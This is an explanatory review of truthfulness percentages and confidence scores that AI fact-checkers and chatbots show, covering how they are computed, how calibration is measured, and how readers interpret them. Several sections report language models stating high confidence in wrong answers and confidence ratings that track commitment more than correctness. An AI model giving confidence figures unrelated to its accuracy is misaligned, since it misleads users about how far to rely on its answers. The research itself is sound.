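# Truthfulness percentages on AI outputs: effects on trust, understanding and opinion

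## What a truthfulness percentage is and what is claimed for it

A truthfulness percentage is a number from 0 to 100% that an AI system shows with a claim or with its own answer to indicate how true or reliable the content is. Such numbers appear in automated fact-checkers, which take a claim, look for evidence and return a judgement, and researchers have also tried them on chatbots. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people a fact-checker of this kind. One screen displayed the claim that a windmill could turn until it fell apart without producing the energy that went into building it. The system's verdict, "False", appeared next to the claim with a certainty of 31%.

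Warren and colleagues meant that 31% as the system's certainty about its verdict, "False", but it is easy to misread. A reader could take it as the chance that the claim is true, which fits the verdict because a claim with a 31% chance of being true is probably false. But readers who take it as the chance that the verdict is right may well decide that the windmill claim is probably true, since 31% is less than even odds. The number can't have been a plain probability that the verdict was right, because the system weighed three labels (true, false, not enough information), and the likeliest of three labels always has a probability of at least a third. The researchers based it on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the labels.

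### Four quantities behind one percent sign

A *claim score* rates a claim, regardless of who made it. *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source fact-checker that gives any claim a user types in a "reliability score" from 0% (completely false) to 100% (completely true). The tool recommends sharing a claim only if it scores above 60%. Scores between these extremes are ambiguous. A score of 70% could mean that the claim has a 70% chance of being true, or that it is mostly right with some errors.

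*Answer confidence* describes how likely the AI's own answer or verdict is to be correct. One way to get it is to ask the model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) includes a prompt for rating how likely the answer is to be correct as a whole number from 0 to 100, with 70 described as "moderately confident". In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues put 85% under an answer in chatbot mock-ups to signal high confidence and 30% to signal low confidence. The windmill screen is also an example of answer confidence.

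A *support share* is a count. The method in *FActScore* (2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each hold a single piece of information, and checks every one against a chosen source such as an encyclopedia. It goes below the level of the sentence because a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported facts; with ChatGPT, 40% of sentences did. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, gives the arithmetic:

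$$\text{support share} = \frac{\text{facts that the source supports}}{\text{all facts in the text}}$$

The percentage counts every fact equally, so a wrong middle name in a biography lowers it as much as a wrong cause of death does. Omissions don't lower it, so a short, cautious text can score well while leaving out most of what the reader wanted to know.

*System accuracy* is the percentage of past cases that a system got right. It stays the same from case to case, however easy or hard each one is. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, gave people machine help in detecting deception and varied the machine's stated accuracy from 87% down to 50%.

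Suppose that a screen shows "70%" next to the claim that coffee stunts children's growth. What a reader ought to conclude depends entirely on the kind of number it is:

| The 70% is a... | What follows for the coffee claim |
|---|---|
| claim score | The claim is probably true, or largely true. |
| answer confidence, next to the verdict "False" | The claim is probably false. |
| support share | Evidence backs seven of every ten statements in the AI's write-up. The coffee claim may or may not be among them. |
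| system accuracy | The system got 70 of every 100 past claims right. Any other claim would carry the same number. |

Confusing claim scores with answer confidence is the mistake most likely to cause trouble. If a system has only two verdicts and picks "False", its claim score (read as a probability) is 100 minus its answer confidence, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will think the system rated the claim as probably true. Some displays also combine different quantities. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) tested one that gave the probability that a claim was true in text, beside a pie chart of the evidence for and against it. These numbers can differ. If nine weak studies support a claim and one strong study contradicts it, a pie chart that counts studies would show 90% support, but the claim might be only 50% likely to be true.

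### From warning labels to scores

Facebook, Instagram and TikTok started by putting icons and short labels such as "false information" on posts that fact-checkers had disputed. Tang and colleagues point out that a lot of misinformation isn't wholly false, because it mixes facts with opinion and personal experience or concerns a question on which the evidence conflicts. Such posts are often labelled "false" anyway, and people then start to doubt the labels. A one-word verdict also doesn't show how certain the system was. Graded scores are meant to fix both problems, and the data that researchers use to test fact-checkers have also moved towards graded scores. In *VeriTaS* (2026), a large collection of fact-checked claims, an automated pipeline gives each claim a veracity score between −1 and 1, and the people who checked a small sample used a seven-point scale that allows for uncertainty.

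A single percentage can't show whether a claim is partly true or its truth is uncertain. A claim that is certainly half right would score 50%, and so would a claim that is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this problem as a limitation of their study and call for interfaces that show both the trustworthiness of the information and the system's certainty. They also concede that a fine-grained score explains little when a post contains several claims, some true and some false.

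### The claim for percentages

In a March 2025 review of earlier work, Tang and colleagues also write that percentage indicators of truthfulness notably increase people's trust in a system and help them understand its decisions. This claim needs testing. They add that the relation between such indicators and "the degree of change in users' opinions" has not been established.

They cite only one source for the positive part, Chien, Yang and Yu's 2022 study of a fake-news detector called XFlag. One study is thin support for a general statement about percentages. The part they leave open contains two separate questions, whether a verdict with a percentage moves people further than the verdict alone, and whether a high percentage moves them further than a low one. The answers could differ, because people might respond to the presence of a number and pay little attention to its size.

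### Trust, reliance, comprehension and opinion change

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines trust as the attitude that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is what a person observably does with the system's advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the same distinction.

Researchers mostly measure *self-reported trust* by asking people about it, and the questions vary a good deal. Tang and colleagues asked people how much they agreed that they had trusted the information the assistant provided. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues asked how much people would trust the chatbot's responses, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the windmill experiment, the trust score was the sum of ten items, some of them about whether the system was honest and whether its developers had good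 intentions. A percentage could easily raise one of these scores without changing the others.

People show *reliance* on a system only when they can choose whether to use it. In the windmill experiment, participants could either use the AI's prediction or do more research. Those who reported more trust followed the system more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), and trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and agreement for each of its three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Those can't be right alongside a positive overall figure, given how close the groups' averages were. Their average is −0.29, exactly the paper's figure for the correlation between trust and the use of evidence, so they are probably the group figures for that correlation.

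People do not always rely most on the source they trust most. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI and rated them higher as sources of knowledge, but they relied more on AI because social barriers kept them from turning to the experts.

*Comprehension* is understanding what the number means and why the system reached its verdict. Researchers can ask people whether they feel they understand (felt comprehension) or give them a question with a right answer (tested comprehension). The chatbot study asked people whether they had enough information to evaluate the response, which is close to felt comprehension. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) included a small test in which participants had to say which side the AI's response had taken. Some answered incorrectly, and those who moved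 away from the AI's position had often misread it.

*Opinion change* is the difference between a person's belief in a claim before and after seeing the AI's output. Wu and colleagues studied an AI that expressed its confidence in words, not percentages. They had 304 people rate their belief on a slider from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true) before and after the AI's response, and blocked the 50% mark so that everybody had to take a side. The slider shows both how far a person moves and whether they cross the middle, which is a *reversal*. Someone who goes from 90% to 55% has moved 35 points but still believes the claim, while someone who goes from 52% to 48% has reversed by moving only 4 points. A study that records only whether people accept or reject the claim would not detect the larger change.

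An AI's influence can look much larger when a study counts everyone who moved toward the AI's suggestion than when it counts only those who changed sides. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), an AI told people whether health statements were true or false. Between 40 and 90% of participants moved toward the AI's suggestion, depending on the statement and the type of feedback. Only 9 to 50% changed sides, including people who began with no opinion.

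A score can affect a reader's trust, understanding, reliance and belief very differently, as an invented example shows. Ana is 85% sure that coffee stunts children's growth. A fact-checking tool gives the claim a score of 20%. She likes the precision, rates her trust in the tool at six out of seven, and says the number is perfectly clear. Asked to explain it, she says that a fifth of the article she read is accurate, but the designers meant a one-in-five chance that the claim is true. She relies on the tool, forwarding its verdict to a parents' group without checking it, yet her own belief falls only to 80%. An experimenter who asked Ana only about trust would call the percentage a success, while one who measured her belief would find almost no effect. Her brother could easily show the reverse pattern. He rates his trust at two out of seven but reads the score correctly, and his belief drops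 from 85% to 30% because the number prompted him to look the matter up.

### Two ways to run the experiment

Logs of real conversations provide little evidence of how truthfulness percentages affect people, because they record what users type next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, leave private beliefs largely unobserved. Researchers therefore run experiments, using two basic designs.

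In a *between-groups* design, the researcher randomly assigns each person to a group that sees one version of the screen. One group might get a verdict with a percentage and another the verdict alone, and the researcher compares the groups' average answers afterwards. This suits trust in an unfamiliar system, which people can hardly rate before they have seen it. The chatbot study used this design with 5,151 people, each of whom saw one example. But comparing averages can't show how much any individual's view changed. If a percentage raises the answers of half a group by 20 points and lowers those of the other half by 20, the average stays the same and the percentage appears to have no effect.

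A *before-and-after* design asks each person the same question twice, so it is the only one of the two designs that measures an individual's opinion change. It also needs fewer people, because each person's first answer accounts for much of the variation between people. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that detecting a small effect takes about 1,000 people with a single measurement and 200 to 600 with two.

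The usual worry about asking people the same question twice is that their first answer will affect their second, for instance because they want to look consistent. Jordan and colleagues tested this by running six political-opinion experiments on three samples, 13,163 people in all, with the question asked either once or twice. Asking twice gave a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The reduction was modest on average, and they still recommend asking twice for most purposes. If the same holds for AI fact-checks, before-and-after studies will tend to understate opinion change somewhat.

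To find out what a truthfulness percentage adds to a verdict, a researcher has to measure people's belief before and after they see it, and also randomly assign some people to see the verdict without the percentage. Otherwise, if someone's belief in a claim falls from 80% to 40% after reading "False, 90%", the researcher can't tell whether it would have fallen just as far after reading "False".

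## How the percentage is calculated and how accurate it is

The researchers chose the percentages shown in the chatbot mock-ups, 85% or 30%, but a working system has to produce its own. It can take a probability from the model, ask the model how confident it is, compare the model's repeated answers to the same question, or split a text into small claims and check each one.

### Reading a probability off the model

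A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "true" and "false". It calculates a raw score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. A fact-checker can then show either the probability of the most likely category as its answer confidence, or the probability of "true" as a claim score.

A language model can do the same job, because it writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, ask a model for its verdict on a claim $c$. They add up the probabilities of all the tokens that would mean "true" (the set $T$) and of all those that would mean "false" (the set $F$):

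$$p_T = \sum_{w \in T} P(w \mid c), \qquad p_F = \sum_{w \in F} P(w \mid c)$$

The model's certainty is calculated as the difference between the two sums. If "true" gets 70% and "false" gets 30%, the certainty is 40%, even though the model favours "true". But if the two most likely tokens belong to the same verdict, the certainty is set to 100%. Oddly, a model that splits its 70% between the spellings "True" (38%) and "true" (32%) therefore gets a certainty of 100%, while a model that puts the whole 70% on one spelling gets 40%.

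Token probabilities are often too high or too low. Developers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted to questions with known answers. But many companies don't let outsiders see their models' token probabilities.

### Asking the model for a number

Anyone can ask a model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ends each multiple-choice question with a request for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and explains that 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among the four options. The model writes the number just as it writes any other text, and no formula ties that number to the evidence.

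When a user submits a claim to Veracity, the open-source fact-checker, its language model decides whether to search the web, reads any results, and writes a reliability score with an explanation. The screen also shows the number of sources and their average credibility rating, but Curtis and colleagues give no formula linking these to the score. The advice on sharing follows a fixed 60% cut-off, but they report no test of whether claims scoring just above it are true more often than claims scoring just below it.

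### Comparing repeated answers

A system can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers give the same year for a treaty, the confidence in that year is 80%. For longer texts, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes extracting the individual claims first, so that each gets its own confidence score.

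The accuracy of the percentage depends heavily on what counts as agreement between answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares several definitions on biographies written by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. When other answers had to imply a claim to count in its favour, the confidence was off by 10 to 15 percentage points on average. When they only had to avoid contradicting it, the error ranged from 16 to 61 points. The looser definition also counts answers that never mention the claim, which probably explains much of the difference.

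Wang and colleagues measure a model's consistency by having it explain a claim twice, first on the assumption that the claim is true and then on the assumption that it is false. A model that has learned Australia's capital will name Canberra both times, even when it is instructed to assume that the capital is Sydney. They combine this measure with the certainty from the token probabilities to get a single confidence score.

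None of these comparisons can expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers give the same wrong year, the confidence is 100%.

### Splitting a text and checking the pieces

The tool in Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues' *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (2025) checks whole texts against the web. A language model breaks the text into sentences and the sentences into atomic claims, and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself (replacing "this treatment" with the treatment's name, for example). The tool then searches the web for each claim and picks out the most relevant passages, and the model judges whether each passage supports the claim. The score is

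$$\text{credibility score} = \frac{\text{pieces of evidence that support the claims}}{\text{all pieces of evidence}}$$

The tool colours a sentence red if its score is below 0.3, orange if it is from 0.3 up to 0.6, and green if it is 0.6 or above. It also gives a score for the whole text. Users can exclude a source they distrust and see how the scores change.

The formula counts pieces of evidence, so its result can differ from a support share, which counts statements. Suppose a sentence contains two statements, and the tool finds five passages that support the first and one that fails to support the second. The sentence scores 83% and turns green, although its support share is 50%.

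The formula as printed includes passages the tool labels "irrelevant" in its denominator, so a true claim can get a low score just because the search returned irrelevant passages. When Boonsanong and colleagues examined 30 wrong predictions, they traced 16 to the evidence search, 8 to badly formed claims and 6 to the model's judgement of the evidence.

They also tested the tool on about 1,000 chatbot responses in which people had marked the errors. It scored 0.84 on ChatGPT's responses and 0.87 on Llama 2's, on a scale where 1 means finding every false sentence without a false alarm. For this test, they set the cut-off for calling a sentence false at 0.3, where the red band ends. So the results suggest that the tool can spot false sentences, but they don't show that a sentence scored 70% is more likely to be true than one scored 50%.

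### Two cases in which the percentage misleads

An answer about paracetamol might make ten statements. Nine are true but trivial, such as that it relieves pain, comes in tablets and is sold in pharmacies. The tenth gives a daily dose high enough to destroy the liver. The support share is 90%. FACTS & EVIDENCE would also give 90% if it found three passages for each statement, because 27 of the 30 would be supportive. It would at least colour the dangerous sentence red, but a reader who saw only the overall score would have no warning. Adding ten more trivial truths would raise the score to 95% without making the answer safer.

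A claim score of 50% can mean that the claim is half true or that nobody knows whether it is true. "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" is half true and needs a correction, because her second was in chemistry. "Marie Curie ate porridge on 3 March 1902" needs evidence, and there is probably none either way. Veracity would treat both claims the same way at 50%, by withholding its sharing recommendation.

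A separate verdict for missing evidence would distinguish it from other reasons for a score near 50%. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, built a fact-checker that can answer "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". It answered "uncertain" on 6 of 95 claims, of which 3 were true and 3 false. To grade the system, Yang had to convert each verdict and its confidence $p$ into a probability that the claim was true: $p$ for "confirmed", $1-p$ for "refuted", and 0.5 for "uncertain". If a screen showed only this probability, readers could not tell an "uncertain" verdict from a "confirmed" or "refuted" verdict with a confidence of 0.5.

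### Calibration and how to measure it

A percentage that stands for the probability that a claim is true is calibrated if it matches the share of claims with that score that are true. For example, if a fact-checker gives 100 claims a score of 85% and 65 of them are true, the scores are 20 points too high.

*Expected calibration error* measures this gap across a whole range of scores. Researchers sort the $n$ scores into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compare the average score in each bin ($\bar p_b$) with the share of claims that are true ($\bar y_b$). They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more claims ($n_b$):

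$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

All 100 claims in the example fall into one bin, so the error is |0.85 − 0.65| = 0.20. The formula ignores the direction of each gap so that overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. If the system scored another 100 claims at 45% and 65 of those were also true, its average score would be 65%, the same as the share of claims that were true, but every score would still be off by 20 points.

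The *Brier score* looks at claims one at a time. It is the average squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, each true claim adds (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 and each false one adds 0.85² = 0.7225, so the average over 65 true and 35 false claims is about 0.27. Lower is better on both measures. The table shows the results for the same 100 claims with other scores.

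| Score given to all 100 claims | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 65% | 0 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

On the Brier score, the overconfident system does worse than one that answers 50% to everything.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can get a calibration error of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, so the row with that result is less impressive than it looks. A system accuracy label gives every answer the same confidence in this way, so it can't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better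 than chance.

Calibration in this sense applies only to probabilities. If Veracity's 70% means "mostly right, with some errors", someone would have to check it against human ratings of how true each claim is.

### How accurate stated confidence is

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected result for someone who guesses at random and always admits it by answering 25%. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 61% of the questions right and still lost to the random guesser, because it was so confident when it was wrong. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, behind both of the older Gemini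 2.5 models.

A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy at telling real portraits from generated ones. (Llama 4 Maverick was 87.5% confident and 58.3% accurate.) On questions about financial documents, the same GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 points. That result comes from Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, who asked six models 41 questions, three times each. The models worked either with only the relevant files or with those files buried among others. Most answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 came with a confidence of 90 or more:

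| Answers with a confidence of 90 or more | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant files only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, buried files | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried files | 98.4% | 81.4% |

Fable 5 looks much better here, but only 65% of its answers with a confidence in the 80s were right (30 of 46), almost exactly as in the invented example above. These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence somewhat, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, such as "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". At first, 72% of the six models' wrong answers on the buried files had a confidence of 80 or more, but that share fell to about 50% after a provisional regrading.

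The gap between stated confidence and accuracy tends to be larger on harder tasks. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model was overconfident when predicting dates or yes-or-no outcomes. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) covers 87 open conjectures in geometry. On average, the model put its chance of settling a conjecture at 62%, but it settled nine (10%). Its estimates were still useful for choosing which conjectures to try, since it settled 3 of the 8 it had rated at 80–89% and 2 of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%.

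Accuracy and calibration have both improved on *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale Labs' leaderboard for very hard academic questions. When the exam came out, models got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points (on a version of the measure that penalises large gaps more heavily). By November 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% right with an error of 39. But a model with that accuracy would have the same error if it stated 94% confidence in every answer, so the improvement in calibration might come entirely from knowing more answers. The runner-up's result is more encouraging because it got 46.5% right with an error of only 20, which it couldn't have done by being sure of everything.

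### Stated confidence in fact-checking

Wang and colleagues tested fact-checking directly, using models that judged claims from memory. On scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had a calibration error of 23.5 points, and their combined score cut it to 12.9. GPT-4o mini's errors were larger on claims that require facts from several documents, at 39.4 points for stated confidence and 20.8 for the combined score.

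Yang's results with a newer model, GPT-5.4, look far better. With web search and no option to answer "uncertain", it judged 93 of the 95 claims correctly and had a calibration error of 1 point. But two mistakes are too few to show much about whether the model's confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. Labelling every verdict "98%" would have given a lower calibration error and a slightly better Brier score (0.0206 against 0.0213), although that figure is chosen with the results already known.

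Everyday questions are often less clear-cut than the claims in benchmarks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and published its first results in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded the answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

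Full Fact did not test percentages, and the "confidence problem" in its report's subtitle refers to how chatbots present their answers, but its findings are relevant to percentages too. A claim about voting rules can be true in England and false in Scotland, or true until the law changes, so a score is meaningless without a place and a date. Comparing repeated answers wouldn't reveal an outdated figure if the chatbot gave the same one each time.

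### Confidence as commitment

Stated confidence may be unreliable partly because it reflects something other than the chance that an answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model was later shown its own answer and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". This let Kumaran test whether the earlier rating better predicted the model's choice or the answer's correctness.

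The models' confidence ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness. The first four models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 with its reasoning switched off) answered short factual questions and exam questions. Their 0-to-100 ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for rescaled token probabilities. On the exam questions, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 more than 98% of the time. The pattern also held for four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 with reasoning on). Each was tested on four benchmarks, and confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Across all the tests of both groups, the average difference in AUROC was 0.16.

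A simple objection to this is that if a model submits an answer whenever its confidence is above some threshold, confidence will predict that choice very well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran took the first four models' confidence ratings on a labelled scale and removed the part that token probabilities could account for. If the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. It still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Gemma 4's internal activity also predicted the choice better than correctness. Using activity from right after the model had answered, before the choice had been mentioned, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.94 for the choice and about 0.66 for correctness.

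It makes sense for fact-checkers to show token probabilities instead of stated confidence when the model answers immediately, but this advantage disappeared with reasoning models. Kumaran could compare the two measures for reasoning models in seven cases, and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four. A reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over everything it writes before its answer, and the probability of the final token captures little of it.

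## What people understand from the number

If 85% of the answers that a chatbot marks "85%" are correct, the percentage is well calibrated, but it can still mislead readers who think it measures something else. Tang and colleagues claim that percentages help people understand a system's decisions. They can do so only if readers know what the number measures and can use it to see why the system reached its verdict or whether the verdict is sound.

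### What readers take "85%" to mean

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans for an hour each as the first part of their chatbot study. The participants were 16 to 29 years old, three of them under 18, and all used AI at least weekly. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot conversation on a phone about a medicine's side effects, in which the chatbot gave one answer with high confidence and one with low confidence. The mock-ups showed the confidence level as a label, as a percentage (85% or 30%), as a label that opened to show more detail, or in the wording of the answer ("reliable sources agree").

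Everyone thought it would help to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred the percentage to the label because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what it was a percentage of. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One 17-year-old said it suggested that the answer was "100% accurate to what the source said". A 23-year-old took high confidence as a sign that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between readings during the interview, perhaps partly because a later mock-up explained the rating by the quality of the sources.

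Suppose a chatbot lists ten side effects of a medicine and marks the list "85%". A reader who takes this as the chance that the list is correct might ask a pharmacist to confirm it. A reader who takes it as the share of items that are accurate would expect one or two errors and try to find them. Someone who thinks it measures fidelity to the source would want to know how good the source is, and someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the list would do nothing. The first two readings are reasonable guesses, because answer confidence and support shares are both reported as percentages. The last is the riskiest, because a model can write "85%" without having checked anything.

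The exact meaning matters less to people who use the number only to decide how much to check. The same 17-year-old said that confidence would help him judge "how much research I should put in myself", and under almost any interpretation a 30% answer needs more research than an 85% one. But he also said he would want 100% for a question about his health, and Gemma 4 gave that rating to almost all its exam answers in Kumaran's experiments.

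Not all participants preferred percentages. Some found them vague because nothing on the screen explained how the chatbot had arrived at the number or what it stood for. Several thought a label was enough for simple questions and wanted a percentage only for complicated or important ones. Warren and colleagues also showed the same percentage under three names ("confidence", "reliability" and "certainty"), but they don't report which one people understood best.

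Eight people, all under 30, are enough to show that these interpretations exist, but not how common they are. The survey that followed, of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, could have shown that, but it included no question about what a percentage means.

### Wanting a number and asking for one

Almost all survey respondents (94.7%) checked some chatbot answers but not all; 39 people never checked and 14 always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reading the sources the AI provided, and seeing what other internet users had written. The two least common were asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots.

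Yet 79% of people considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health and medical advice, as did 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Warren and colleagues didn't ask why so few people requested a rating. Many may never have thought of it, and others may have doubted that the chatbot's reply would be worth much. It's also easy to call something important in a survey.

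About 79% of respondents were at least moderately confident in their ability to evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, but only 10% believed that chatbots gave them very much of the information they needed to judge whether a response was trustworthy. The survey could not show whether this confidence was justified.

### Numbers and words

A chatbot can also express its confidence in words. According to earlier research on people, summarized in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), words are often more natural and intuitive, while numbers are usually less ambiguous and more precise.

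People attach different probabilities to words such as "possible", and a reader's interpretation also depends on what the word describes. According to the research that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews, people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. When events are equally common, they take it to mean a higher probability if the consequences are severe. A "possible" heart attack would therefore sound likelier than a "possible" rash if the two were equally common.

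*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares language models' interpretations of probability phrases, such as "unlikely", with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of people. The models rank the phrases in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. If a model also uses the phrases this way when it writes, readers will infer lower probabilities than the model assigns.

Percentages avoid these problems, but the interviews revealed a different one. "85%" gives an exact amount without specifying what it measures. Words usually come in a sentence that makes this clear. For example, "this is probably the right dose" is clearly about the dose, not about how many of the chatbot's sentences match its source. A caption such as "Of 100 answers with this score, about 85 are correct" could fix both problems, provided that it was true. Warren and colleagues similarly recommend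 telling users what a score represents and how the system calculates it.

People need some signal of a model's confidence because they judge it poorly from an ordinary answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. Each person saw 40 answers, either from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, or from GPT-4o to trivia questions. They read the model's explanation of each answer but never saw its confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

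The first 122 participants saw the models' default explanations. These participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread them roughly evenly over the levels of model confidence, so the set probably held more low-confidence answers than people are used to getting.

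The other 179 participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates rose with each step towards more confident wording. They also trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words) more than its short ones (median 34 words), although length did not indicate accuracy. They trusted both more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Yet the long explanations were no better than the bare statements for telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54, against 0.57).

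Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched, such as ratings of answers worded "I am not sure" when the token probability was low. In these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that readers can use wording that matches the model's confidence. It doesn't show whether a percentage would work better or worse, because no participant saw one.

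An earlier paper, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), tested how expressing uncertainty in words affects people's decisions. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", regardless of whether they were correct. This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw AI answers without such phrases (75% against 81%) and got more questions right (73% against 64%). Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People who saw no AI answers got 74% right, about the same as the best AI group.

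Participants had different theories about why the AI was unsure. Of the 186 who saw uncertain answers, 102 thought that it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Ten blamed the difficulty of the question. A few suspected motives such as avoiding liability or appearing more human. The phrasing influenced these theories. After "I'm not sure", 21% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% after the impersonal phrases. So with words, too, readers can understand that an answer is uncertain without knowing why.

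### Feeling informed and being informed

Kim and colleagues also asked people whether they had a good understanding of what the AI's answers were based on and when they might be wrong. The average rating was about 4 out of 5 in every group, whether or not the AI used uncertain phrases. Reading "I'm not sure" therefore improved people's answers but didn't make them feel they understood the AI any better.

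In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation of it. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, far below the 76% that the researchers had told them the AI had achieved. The explanation did not raise their accuracy further, but it raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81.

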